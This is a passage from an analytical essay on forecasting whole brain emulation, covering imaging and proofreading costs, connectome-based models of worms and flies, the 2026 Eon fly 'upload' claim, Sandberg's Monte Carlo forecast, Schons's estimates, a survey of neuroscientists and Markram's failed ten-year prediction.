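| Wellcome estimate | 4.4 | 100 | 270,000 |

Imaging a human brain in ten years would therefore take between 27,000 and 120,000 microscopes. Only the LICONN figure comes from completed imaging, and that imaging covered a very small sample. Zanichelli and colleagues write that 40 to 50 microscopes working at the Allen Institute's planned rate could image a mouse brain in five years, but it would take 84 to 92 at that rate. They may have counted pairs of microscopes instead of individual ones.

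Light microscopes could get much faster. The ExA-SPIM microscope records 946 million voxels a second and has imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron. If it could maintain that speed with voxels as small as LICONN's, it would image about 63 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain would then take about 19,000 microscope-years, or ten years with 1,900 microscopes. At the upper estimate of $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost less than $500 million. Nobody has combined that speed with that resolution, and that cost excludes tissue preparation and storage. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, the images of one human brain would fill 2.4 billion terabytes. The best compression method that Zanichelli and colleagues cite shrinks such images up to 128 times, which would leave about 19 million terabytes.

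Proofreading is the larger obstacle. Schons, one of Zanichelli's coauthors, estimates that it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, proofreading 86 billion human neurons would take 3.4 trillion hours. That is probably too high, because the cerebellum has many neurons and the great majority of them are small.

Volume gives a better estimate of proofreading time. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google released in 2025, checks whether a proposed join between two fragments would produce a realistic neuron. Schons reports that it raises proofreading speed to about 67,200 cubic microns an hour and cuts the human work about eightyfold. That implies an earlier speed of about 840 cubic microns an hour, at which a mouse brain would take 520 million hours. The Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to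 $21 billion, or $13 to $40 for each of those hours, so the two sources roughly agree.

With PATHFINDER, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours, or 3,300 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about 900 years for 10,000 full-time proofreaders. Many researchers expect to automate proofreading soon, according to Schons. But an error rate that people can correct by hand in a mouse brain would leave about 2,700 times as much work in a human brain.

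### The maps so far and what they cost

Worms and flies are the only adult animals with complete, proofread brain maps. In larger brains, researchers have so far mapped samples of about a cubic millimetre.

| Tissue | Year | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, nervous system | 1986 | 0.002 (whole body) | 300 | Complete, combined from several animals |
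| Fruit fly, female brain | 2024 | 0.04 | 139,255 | Complete, with over 50 million synapses |
| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | 1 | about 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | 1 | about 120,000 | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |

The fly map took 33 person-years of proofreading, and a human brain has 30 million times the volume of a fly brain. The last two rows are better described as imaged than mapped, because nobody has checked most of the tracing.

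After inflation, the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 for recent work on small animals, or roughly tenfold every 17 years over about 38 years. But Zanichelli and colleagues built their cost curve from only three projects, each on a different species (a worm, a fly and a fish), plus experts' estimates of current costs. That is too little data to tell whether the decline is steady. Mouse neurons are so much larger that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 each, by Schons' figure, or $70 billion for 70 million neurons. This is several times the Wellcome estimate.

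Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the full cost per neuron to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. At the historical rate of decline, the cost would take about 86 years to fall from $1,000 to one cent, but automation could make it fall faster. Schons expects that once software does nearly all the proofreading, a first mouse map will cost a few hundred million dollars at most. He multiplies by a thousand to estimate about $100 billion for a first human map, which is still more than a dollar per neuron.

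The main public effort on the mouse brain in 2026 is BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. The Allen Institute's project is part of it, and so was a $33 million project led by Harvard to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected the Harvard project's funding in early 2025, though the technical work appeared to be continuing. According to Schons, the programme aims to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. These targets are useful to forecasters because anyone can check whether the programme has met them.

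### What a wiring map doesn't show

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but it doesn't directly show how strongly a signal at one synapse affects the next cell. That depends on the chemical a neuron releases and the receptors that detect it, and electron microscope images show little of either. Modellers usually estimate strength from the number of synapses and predict from a neuron's appearance whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They also have to estimate how easily each cell fires, which depends on ion channels that the images don't show.

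Some signals bypass the wiring. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The worm has more than 300 of them, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between neuropeptides and receptors. Neuropeptides are one kind of neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole circuits respond, often for minutes or hours. Electrical junctions between neurons are also easy to miss in a scan, because they span a gap only about 2 nanometres wide.

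It isn't clear how exact the map has to be. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave normally. Perhaps many connections don't matter much, or perhaps each animal's other properties compensate for its particular wiring. If the second explanation is right, a modeller who combines one worm's wiring with another's recordings would go wrong.

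### Testing models built from the wiring

Randi and colleagues tested the worm's map in 2023. They used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and watched the others with calcium imaging, in which active cells glow. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. As Zanichelli and colleagues report, the signals often differed from those the anatomy predicted, and many of the fast ones depended on the packets from which neurons release peptides. This is strong evidence against treating a wiring map as a circuit diagram, at least in the worm, because the experimenters triggered the signals rather than inferring them from correlations.

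Wiring has predicted more in flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from about 127,400 neurons of the fly connectome. They used simple integrate-and-fire neurons and gave every synapse the same strength. That strength was the only number they adjusted, setting it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals a second drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model with experiments in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies, and 91% of its 164 predictions were correct.

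That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming, where signals travel from sense organs to muscles along fairly well-known paths. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, while a real brain is always active. The model also has no electrical junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other cells. Getting the right neurons to respond is easier than reproducing a whole brain's activity over time.

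A fly model by Lappalainen and colleagues shows more clearly how much the wiring contributes. They used the connectome of part of the visual system to build a network of about 45,000 neurons, then trained it to detect motion in film clips. Although they never trained it on recordings from flies, its neurons developed properties known from real ones, such as the preference of certain cells for motion in one direction. When the researchers altered the wiring, or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, the model performed much worse. Its performance therefore depended on the connectome, although training had to supply the settings the connectome lacked.

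The evidence from fish is similar but on a smaller scale. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brainstem and built a very simple model of how the fish holds its eyes in position. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in 20 other fish. One animal's wiring can therefore help predict activity in others when the circuit is stable and the question is about group averages.

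BAAIWorm, a worm model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, has much more biological detail. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. The model moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. However, its builders could check only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings, and they assigned settings to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

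They also adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the model's neurons resembled those in recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from -1 to 1. Because they fitted the model to those correlations, the match can't confirm that the synapses are right. Many combinations of settings can produce the same activity. This problem affects every detailed brain model and gets worse as modellers add more unknown settings.

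The Allen Institute modelled part of the mouse visual cortex using about 52,000 detailed neurons and inferred wiring. Independent studies confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the cortex is connected, but a later comparison found that the model's electrical currents didn't match recordings. Researchers improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. Modelling normally progresses this way, but it doesn't give a forecaster a quantity to extrapolate.

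### The fly "upload" of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside an animation of its brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

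*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The software then reads a few hand-picked neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". An existing body model called NeuroMechFly carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

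NeuroMechFly could already walk and groom. Eon simulated none of the thousands of nerve cord neurons that turn a real fly's brain commands into leg movements. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. The demonstration therefore added little evidence about the brain model beyond what Shiu's team had published.

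Eon's technical post was far more careful than its headline. It described the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative" and said the work didn't prove that structure alone could recover the fly's full behaviour. Andregg later argued that uploading comes in degrees. His argument has some merit, since Shiu's model includes about 91% of the fly's neurons and real wiring, which brings it close to the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues require of an emulation. But their minimum doesn't require accuracy, and by Andregg's argument Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it.

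The objections came from both supporters and sceptics of brain emulation. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies called for the field to agree on criteria for success. Eon was aiming to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, although there is no mouse connectome to build it from.

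Researchers at the University of Washington answered the claim in *The digital sphinx* by placing a model of the worm's nervous system inside a virtual fly and training an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly learned to walk, even though worms have no legs. So when a trained component can make up for a brain model's faults, realistic movement is poor evidence that the brain model is correct.

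Peer reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted better controls. The researchers had suggested that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, but hadn't tested one. One reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuit might have contributed a useful rhythm. The experiment also differs from Eon's system, which used Shiu's fly brain and controllers that other researchers had already trained. Shuffling the connectome and repeating the test would be a simple way to find out whether the wiring mattered in either case.

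### Why fixed synapses can't learn

A male fly that a female has rejected remembers the experience and courts differently afterward. Shiu's model could not do this, because its synapses never change. Once the activity caused by the rejection had died away, the model would return to its earlier state and respond to the next female in the same way. A loop of neurons that keep one another firing can hold information for a while even with fixed synapses, but long-term memory requires a lasting change in the network.

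To make that change, a model needs a learning rule, which can be written in general form as:

New strength = old strength + change(activity before the synapse, activity after it, chemical signals)

A common version strengthens a synapse when the first neuron fires just before the second and weakens it when the order is reversed. The "change" function may vary between types of neuron, and real brains also grow new connections and remove old ones.

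A scan can at best reveal the old strength, because it captures a single moment and the rule describes change over time. Researchers can't scan the same brain again later because the first scan destroys it. They could compare trained animals with untrained ones, but any difference due to training would have to stand out from the large natural differences between individuals. The alternative is to stimulate and record the same neurons in living tissue. The most precise method, which uses an electrode on each of two cells, is too laborious for mapping large circuits.

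The rule may also depend on chemistry that most models leave out. In larval zebrafish, long-term habituation, a lasting decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, requires the fish to make new proteins. A simple formula might still summarise the result without tracking each protein, but somebody would have to find it and show that it works. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no substantial dataset on such changes in zebrafish, though it is one of the easiest animals to collect this data from.

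### Why the worm is still unfinished

Sceptics often point out that scientists have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Computing power isn't the reason, since Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but it can't reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour, including learning.

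The 1986 map lacked most of what a modeller needs. It combined data from several animals and didn't include synaptic strengths. Many of the worm's neurons use graded voltages instead of all-or-nothing spikes, so a model has to track more than spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few cells. OpenWorm had to borrow some ion channel values from other species. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, although Randi's experiment suggests they are essential.

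Recording a worm's neural activity is also difficult. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons. Nobody has funded an institute to collect all the necessary data, and no single laboratory has all the skills required.

The worm's history could therefore mean either that wiring maps are much less useful than people hoped, or that the worm is an awkward and neglected animal, so the failure to model it is weak evidence about other animals. A reader responding to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* defended the second view. The reader argued that in a brain of a few hundred neurons, each cell has a special job and a mistake in one can ruin the result, while in a larger brain cells are more interchangeable and the pattern of connections matters more. The success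 of Shiu's simplified neurons fits this idea. Another reader replied that large brains tolerate random errors but not the same error in every cell. A tiny dose of LSD changes a person's whole experience, and leaving an important chemical signal out of a model could have equally widespread effects.

### The case for recording more activity

Schons believes the main shortage is data for setting the models' parameters, including recordings of living brains. On this view, modelling has progressed slowly because researchers have had too little of this data, and it could speed up as recordings improve.

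*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives the share of neurons that researchers have recorded at once. No animal yet has both a finished wiring map and recordings of nearly all its neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | about 50% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | about 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | about 80% |
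| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% imaged and traced | about 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% imaged | about 0% |

Recordings of neural activity are improving quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues measure them by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of samples per second, counting at most 200 samples per second as useful. By this measure, recordings have grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. In one zebrafish, researchers recorded at least 25,000 neurons about 200 times a second, a quarter of the neurons needed for a complete recording at that speed.

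Whole-brain recording is much further away in mice. The largest recording covers about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million samples per second, while a complete one would need 14 billion. At the recent rate of growth, closing this gap would take about 33 years, but it could take longer because light scatters in brain tissue, and microscopes can't see individual neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if ever. For humans, the gap is over a thousand times larger, and the methods involve opening the skull and altering the neurons' genes.

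More recordings also won't be enough if researchers only observe neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of 1.57. Extending the predictions to about two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms. Two neurons that are active together may be influencing each other or responding to a third, and passive recordings often can't show which.

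Stimulating some neurons while recording others is more informative than recording alone, and a connectome can suggest which neurons to test. A fly has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them share synapses, so Pospisil and colleagues propose concentrating on those 2 million pairs. This works only if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, which Randi's results in the worm give reason to doubt.

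Nobody can record the activity of a whole mammalian brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then using that relationship to predict activity from a scan of a larger brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The forecast for a human emulation depends on it because a dead donor's brain can provide structure and chemistry but no activity.

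The first good test will probably come from a zebrafish. Scientists at Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual task, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In 2025 they published the recordings as ZAPBench, a public benchmark for predicting the fish's later activity from its earlier activity. Training on two other fish didn't improve one early model's predictions. The team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. Modellers can then measure how much more the fish's own wiring improves predictions than a shuffled version does. If they repeated that test every year with better models, forecasters would have their first measurement of how fast modelling is improving.

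## Combining the parts into a range of dates

Sandberg's 2014 model combines the level of detail, scanning, neuroscience and the price of computing into a single forecast. It uses the Monte Carlo method, generating 100,000 possible futures by drawing each uncertain input at random, then counting how many of them contain a brain emulation by a given year.

### One draw by hand

The table lists the inputs, what Sandberg had to support each one, and a made-up draw that is easy to follow on paper.

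| Input | How Sandberg draws it | What supports it | Example draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Around detailed electrophysiology, give or take one level | An informal poll at the 2007 workshop | Electrophysiology, 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, each tenfold step equally likely | Nothing | $30 million |
| Hardware curve | An S-shaped curve fitted to past prices | Measurements, up to the early 2000s | Tenfold every 5.6 years |
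| Start of serious scanning work | Any year from 2014 to 2044 | Nothing | 2030 |
| Time to a working scan | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 | Analogy with the human genome project | 12 years |
| Time to enough neuroscience | A wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years | Nothing | 35 years |

The first two draws determine how cheap computing has to become:

10^22 FLOP/s ÷ $30 million = 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per dollar

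The third draw determines when it becomes that cheap. Sandberg's program picks data points at random from the historical record, using some twice and leaving others out, and fits a curve to them, so each selection gives a slightly different curve. The example assumes that a dollar bought a million operations per second in 2007, that this number grows tenfold every 5.6 years (one of the roadmap's rates), and that the curve hasn't started to flatten. Computing per dollar then has to grow by 8.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 48 years, so the hardware is ready in 2055.

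Scanning and neuroscience both count from the same starting year. Work that starts in 2030 gives a scan in 2042 and enough neuroscience in 2065. (If the program draws a negative duration, it flips the sign, so no project finishes before it begins.) The emulation arrives with the last of the three:

Arrival = maximum (2055, 2042, 2065) = 2065

Raising the budget to $1 billion brings the hardware forward to 2046, but emulation still arrives in 2065. Drawing the next finer level of detail, which needs a thousand times the computing power, delays the hardware until the early 2070s and makes it the last part to arrive. If the curve flattens before computing becomes cheap enough, emulation never arrives in that future.

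### The results, and the futures they leave out

Version 1.2 of the model has a median date of 2064, with half the dates between 2053 and 2080 and a 2.4% chance of an emulation before 2040.

These figures cover only the draws in which an emulation arrives. In 20% of the draws, hardware never becomes good enough. If those draws count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2072. Sandberg warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance of failure. It leaves out other ways to fail, because the model assumes that brains are computable and that somebody can eventually turn a scan into a working emulation. He thought nobody could estimate how likely those assumptions are to be true.

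Hardware is the last part to arrive in 56% of the successful draws, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Which part comes last affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for computers big enough to emulate a human brain. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after so long without visible progress that few people are still watching the field.

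The 8% for scanning deserves little trust, because the model limits how much a project can spend on computers but leaves out the cost of the scan. Schons estimates that a first human wiring map would cost about $100 billion, a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. Sandberg also left out memory, because he expected it to be sufficient many years before processing speed was. At 2026 prices, memory is further than processing speed from what an emulation needs. The model also omits the cost of electricity, although in some draws one emulation would use more power than the whole world generated in 2010.

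The starting year is the easiest guess to update. Sandberg expected a shift from exploratory scans of small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, and his average starting year was 2029. If the shift hasn't happened by late 2026, the possible starts are spread over the remaining years to 2044, and the average moves to 2035. The scanning and neuroscience dates also move about six years later. BRAIN CONNECTS, the American mouse project, arguably already counts as a start, but Sandberg's description is too loose to settle the question.

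### How far the dates move

Sandberg also ran the model with older price data, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and with a plain exponential instead of the S-shaped curve.

| Hardware assumption | Median | Middle half of dates | Never enough hardware | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
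| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Exponential, newer data | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Hardware, in most cases |

The Nordhaus data make emulation less likely, even though they give a median date five years earlier. More than half the draws fail, so the chance of an emulation never reaches 50%. By 2074 it is about 37%, compared with roughly 52% in the main version. The median is earlier because it counts only the draws that succeed, and those tend to need less computing power.

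Removing the ceiling on computing power delays the forecast arrival of emulation by half a century because of the shapes of the curves. Computing power per dollar grew faster after 2000 than in earlier decades. An S-shaped curve can steepen to follow that faster growth and then flatten later. An exponential has one growth rate for the whole record, so the slow decades lower that rate, and the curve reaches every level eventually but late. Sandberg could have fitted a faster exponential to the recent years alone, but he decided against it because a forecaster who can choose where the trend begins can get nearly any rate of progress.

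Later prices suggest that 2115 is too late. If the computing power that $30 million buys keeps growing from its 2026 level at Epoch AI's rates, it would reach the example's 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2050 with 16-bit matrix arithmetic, or in about 2074 with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is improving more slowly.

The newer version may also contain a unit error. It measures hardware in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and by 2100 about 95% of its curves exceed 1.3 × 10^9 MIPS per dollar. The example draw needs only 3.3 × 10^8, if one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, so fewer than one curve in twenty should fall short. Draws with finer detail would fail more often, but a 20% failure rate overall still looks too high. Sandberg also describes 10^27 MIPS as roughly what a model of the brain's proteins would need, whereas the roadmap's figure for that level is 10^26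 FLOP/s, or only 10^20 MIPS. Both discrepancies would be explained if the program had treated requirements in FLOP/s as MIPS, making emulation a million times more demanding than he intended. Checking his code would settle this. If the units were mixed up, correcting them should make hardware arrive earlier than in version 1.2, make neuroscience come last more often, and move the exponential's median decades earlier.

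Even the measured input, computing power per dollar, constrains the arrival date only weakly. Its 90% interval for 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second, although Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for a whole kilogram of computer. The price record shows no flattening yet, so the level at which the curve will flatten has to be extrapolated.

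### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to that ceiling in an earlier version, which used the Nordhaus data and had a median of 2059. In that version, the cost of computing approaches a floor by about 2040. Hanson argued that if the floor is too high for emulation, growing a brain in a womb will be a cheaper way to produce a mind than manufacturing a computer for eons to come. He found this very implausible, since brains are made of floppy proteins and seem far from the best possible design. He accepted that progress in computing could slow down, but saw no reason for it to stop so soon. He also pointed out that a fixed limit on the project's budget amounts to assuming that the economy stops growing.

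Version 1.2 partly addresses the first point. With the newer data, the median computing power per dollar in 2100 is about a trillion times higher, and the share of failed draws falls from 51% to 20%. Sandberg also conceded that a minimum cost per operation is "not obviously true", because a rich enough civilisation could afford enormous resources. The second point still stands, because the budget never exceeds $1 billion in any simulated future. AI companies have already spent far more than that on a single data center, so a sponsor could exceed the limit, though perhaps nobody would pay that much for a brain emulation.

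Hanson's criticism is persuasive about the 20% and the 51%, which mostly result from the curve's shape, but less so about the dates. When neuroscience arrives last, cheaper computing and bigger computing budgets don't make emulation arrive sooner. Sandberg thought the neuroscience was probably impossible to forecast. Forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, but nobody knows which projects are similar until the work is well advanced. Modelling a brain from a scan might turn out to resemble the genome project, which took 13 years, or fusion power, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s.

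### Prerequisites missing from the list

A model with four prerequisites accounts only for delays in those four. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall* that brain emulation depends on a complex network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. The rest may contain bottlenecks, which he defined as slowly developing technologies that would hold up everything else. Emulation can't arrive before its last prerequisite, so adding a forgotten one can't make the forecast date earlier but may make it later. Forecasts with short lists of prerequisites are therefore biased towards early dates.

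Sandberg's list has at least two such gaps. Neither proofreading, the largest cost in making a wiring map, nor the rules by which synapses change as a brain learns has its own entry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls these rules the critical uncertainty and estimates the cost of discovering them. Researchers could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read their chemical state. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need. The post used an AI model for the rough calculations, so the prices are best treated as orders of magnitude, but discovering the learning rules could cost more than the largest computing budget Sandberg allowed for the entire project.

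Alstott was more hopeful about finding bottlenecks, and argued that forecasters can predict them even from noisy forecasts. If one technology is due in 2040 and another in 2070, each with a standard deviation of ten years, the second will arrive later about 98% of the time, even though neither date is reliable. A funder who knows this can put money into the second one now, because faster progress on the first would not change the date of the emulation. This works only for technologies that forecasters have thought to list.

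### Schons's dates and budgets

Schons made his estimate after working on the 2025 report for a year and talking with more than 50 researchers. He thinks an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive between 2029 and 2034. He expects this to cost around $100 million. If it succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

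Schons calls these figures optimistic. He says emulation could "easily" cost ten times as much, with the mouse taking ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. That puts the pessimistic date for a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. All the errors he lists would make emulation later or more expensive, so the late 2040s is closer to an early date than to a median, and it falls in the first quarter of Sandberg's distribution. Schons is also forecasting something easier than copying a particular person. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps.

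Schons's cost estimates are hard to reconcile. His total of tens of billions of dollars is less than the $100 billion he estimates for the wiring map alone at current prices for microscopes and storage. Both figures can be right only if those prices fall several-fold before the work begins. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the world now spends a few tens of millions of dollars a year specifically on brain emulation. Spending $30 billion over 20 years would mean $1.5 billion a year, roughly a hundred times as much. The post broadly accepts Schons's dates but doesn't expect anyone to provide AI-scale funding.

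Schons thinks AI will speed this up a great deal in some places, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen in order. Much of the work is physical, from preparing tissue to running microscopes, and people learn the techniques over years of hands-on practice. His argument has some merit, but his own essay includes a counterexample in PATHFINDER, which sped up proofreading, the most expensive step. The chemistry also doesn't explain decades of delay, since the LessWrong post puts the minimum time for preparing a human brain at several weeks. The delay comes from working out which measurements are necessary and building enough machines to take them, and it is much less clear how much AI could shorten either one.

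Unlike Sandberg's model, Schons's forecast can be tested early. If nobody has a well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish by 2034, the first condition will not have been met on his schedule, and his dates for mouse and human emulations will have to move.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, asked neuroscientists for dates as part of a survey on how brains store long-term memories. Between August and October 2024, they emailed people who had published on the physical traces of memory and people named in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the memory experts $75 and the conference group $20. They reached about 4,100 working addresses, and 312 people responded, of whom 230 finished the survey.

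The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from the original. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that at least one emulation would have existed, separately for a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
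|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human median of 2125 is approximate, because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a list, and after 2095 the list offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2125 could stand for anything from about 2110 to 2137. The neuroscientists could also answer "Never", so their median includes their doubts about whether emulation will arrive, while Sandberg's 2064 assumes that it will. Counting his failed draws gives 2072, which is a fairer comparison and still about half a century earlier than the neuroscientists' date.

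The neuroscientists' answers also seem inconsistent. Their median probability that an emulation could even in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories was 40% given only a preserved brain, and 62% given recordings from the living animal as well. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200, and a behaviourally indistinguishable copy would surely need the original's memories. The medians may come from different people, and some respondents may have imagined better data than either scenario provided, but the gap resembles the one between tasks and occupations in the AI surveys. Some respondents commented that they weren't sure what "emulation" meant, and one respondent called an answer "wild speculation".

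Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group responded, which could have biased the results, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. The survey is more useful as evidence about the inputs. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths, but they reached no consensus on the scale at which a scan would have to capture them. Their estimates of the probability that a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode any memories at all formed two clusters, around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few people held a view near the median of 41%. Sandberg drew his level of detail from a distribution with a single peak, centred on electrophysiology. A forecaster who relied on this survey might use two peaks, which would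 spread the dates further apart without necessarily changing the median much.

### Markram's ten years

Few forecasts of brain simulation have reached their deadlines, and the best known of those that have was wrong. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne to build a biologically accurate model of the brain, told Boston University's *Mind over matter* in 2006 that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime". Three years later, he told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it within 10 years". The talk impressed the filmmaker Noah Hutton, according to a transcript of his documentary *In Silico* from Film Platform (2024), because every other scientist he could find had said that the deepest questions about the brain might take centuries to answer.

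Markram's evidence was a working model of a small part of a rodent's brain. In *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he called it a proof of concept that his team was now scaling up to the human brain. The NZ Herald reported at the time that the model had tens of thousands of neurons, so he needed to scale it up roughly a millionfold. The roadmap's optimistic trend for supercomputers would have delivered a factor of about 500 in ten years. A bigger budget and simpler neurons might have closed some of the gap, but anyone could have done this calculation in 2009, and it would have raised doubts even without considering the neuroscience.

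Markram also couldn't easily have switched to simpler neurons, because he had attacked other people for using them. When the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain in November 2009, Markram wrote to the company calling it a "hoax" and a "scam", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours*.

Even so, in January 2013 the European Commission awarded Markram's Human Brain Project one of two grants worth about a billion euros each. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain* described many neuroscientists as being in an uproar over it. In 2019, when Markram's ten years were up, The Atlantic's *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* reported that no simulated human brain existed. Blue Brain's best-known result was a detailed reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex in 2015,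 roughly the scale Markram had described in 2009. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, leaving brain atlases and a shared computing platform called EBRAINS.

Markram promised a "detailed, realistic" model, and nobody is close to building one. Another team did run a model with 86 billion simple neurons in 2022, and the word "build" in his forecast is vague enough that a generous judge could have counted it, making him only three years out. Markram himself would probably have called that simulation a hoax.

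His failure is weak evidence against Sandberg's model, which gave emulation almost no chance by 2030, but it does show that expertise and a billion euros don't make a date reliable. Smaller animals provide a better test of the component forecasts. The 2008 roadmap identified no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, but eighteen years later nobody has a convincing emulation of a worm or a fly. For both animals, the hardware is ready and the neuroscience is not, whereas in most of Sandberg's draws the neuroscience is ready first. The order could be different for a human brain, which needs vastly more computing power. If neuroscience comes last there too, the date depends mainly on the input for which Sandberg had no data and the widest spread.

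## From an emulated person to superintelligence

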